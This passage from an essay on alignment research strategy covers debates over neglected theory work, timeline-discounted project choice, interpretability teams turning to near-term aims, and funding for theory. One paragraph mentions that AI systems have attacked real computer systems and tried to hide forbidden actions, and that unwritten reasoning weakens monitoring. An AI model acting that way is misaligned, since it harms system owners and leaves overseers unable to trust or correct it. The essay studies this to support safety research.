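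Leo Gao replied that language researchers used to insist that neural networks only imitated the surface of language and that work on them brought nobody closer to real understanding, and they were badly wrong. He suggested that research on current models might also lead to the hard problems in a way nobody can yet foresee. Wentworth answered in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* that bad work is normal in any field, but in alignment the bad work is also the most popular. Gao pointed out that popularity had been a poor guide in AI as well, since few academics liked GPT-2 and the paper on how models improve with scale went almost unnoticed at first.

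Wentworth doesn't count interpretability as part of the problem, and said it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. On interpretability at least, the two disagree less about whether the work is a distraction than about whether it can succeed in time.

Another commenter objected to Wentworth's story about Alice, who gives up because she has "correctly realized" that she is getting nowhere. Nobody has proved that eliciting latent knowledge or debate can't work, and a field can look impossible just because people stop at the first serious difficulty. The objection also supports the wider point that a few months of funding is too short for hard problems.

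The best objection to moving many more people into theory is again about feedback. A commenter quoted Connor Leahy's view that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. If so, a separate community of theorists might spend a decade encouraging one another in the wrong direction. Wentworth prefers to judge a piece of work by whether it will still be useful once the rest of the problem has been solved. The test is sensible, but researchers have to guess the answer, and they will tend to guess in favour of their own work.

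On recruiting physicists, one physics PhD student replied that they were interested but had no idea where to begin. Their only lead was to apply to MATS, which "sounds like a great way to end up doing streetlight research". One comment can't show how many others feel the same, but this student was roughly the kind of person Wentworth wants and couldn't find a theorist to work for, even as an underpaid assistant.

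### Choosing work by how soon it pays off

Researchers who expect powerful AI soon have a reason to avoid slow work even if they think it is neglected. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that it becomes too late for new alignment research to matter. An 18-month project then has a 72% chance of finishing in time (0.8^1.5), and an eight-year project has a 17% chance (0.8^8). The slow project must be worth about four times as much to be the better choice. If the annual chance is only 5%, the chances of finishing in time are 93% and 66%, and the slow project must be worth only about 1.4 times as much.

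Two people who agree that agent foundations is important and that few people work on it can still make opposite choices about whether to join them, if they expect AGI at different times. In early 2024, most of AE Studio's respondents didn't expect AGI within five years. Many researchers presumably have shorter timelines now, so timelines have probably become a more important factor in this choice since the surveys.

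Anthropic's interpretability team made a choice of this kind, which Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to focus on a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how these work together. In the year before the announcement, it moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic research on how models think.

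The change isn't purely a matter of the time horizon, and is mostly because present-day safety work needs interpretability more than it used to. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may no longer reveal what they are up to. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the systems were "thinking" at the time. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

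The team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well. The team chooses these problems partly by comparative advantage and measures progress with experiments. Neither team has said that the long-term goal is worthless, so a member of either could call full reverse-engineering neglected in a survey without contradicting themselves, even though they had just stopped working on it.

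Most of the figures used to measure neglect don't show this kind of change, because both teams still do interpretability and a headcount would put them in the same category as before. A field that is short of time can abandon other kinds of work besides theory, and the long-term part of a popular area may end up with fewer people than the area's total suggests.

AI could also speed up theory, so short timelines don't always favour experiments. In the example with a 20% annual chance, cutting the eight-year project to three years would raise its chance of finishing in time from 17% to 51%. It would then need to be worth only 1.4 times as much as the 18-month project to have the same expected value.

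### Have funders acted on theory?

Some funders have offered money for theory. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from several public and private backers. It invited proposals in areas including computational complexity, game theory and learning theory, as well as empirical topics such as interpretability and monitoring. A few months earlier, Coefficient Giving had said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in 21 areas. Most were empirical, but the list included the theoretical study of how training favours some solutions over others, and conceptual work to clarify the risks from powerful AI.

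These are large sums for such a small part of the field. If a tenth of each went to theoretical or conceptual work, that would be about $6 million, more than twice the $2.5 million that the second Shallow Review found for its theory agendas over two years. But the tenth is a guess, and the size of a call doesn't show which proposals won. The areas also lean towards mathematics that connects to machine learning, so a complexity theorist is much more likely to fit the description than someone who wants to study what a goal is.

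That kind of person is hard to fund. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted that if good work produces nothing outsiders can recognise for years, it is hard to decide whom to fund or to persuade anyone else to contribute. Funders could pay for longer periods and judge people by conversation instead of output, as yams and colleagues recommend for developing Connectors, but they would have to accept wasting more money on people who never produce anything.

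The calls could also help show what is holding theory back. If the two funders published the number of applications, their ratings and the awards for each area, anyone could see whether the funders had turned down strong theoretical proposals for lack of money or had struggled to find enough of them. A larger budget would help in the first case, but in the second it would mostly pay for weaker projects until more people had the training.
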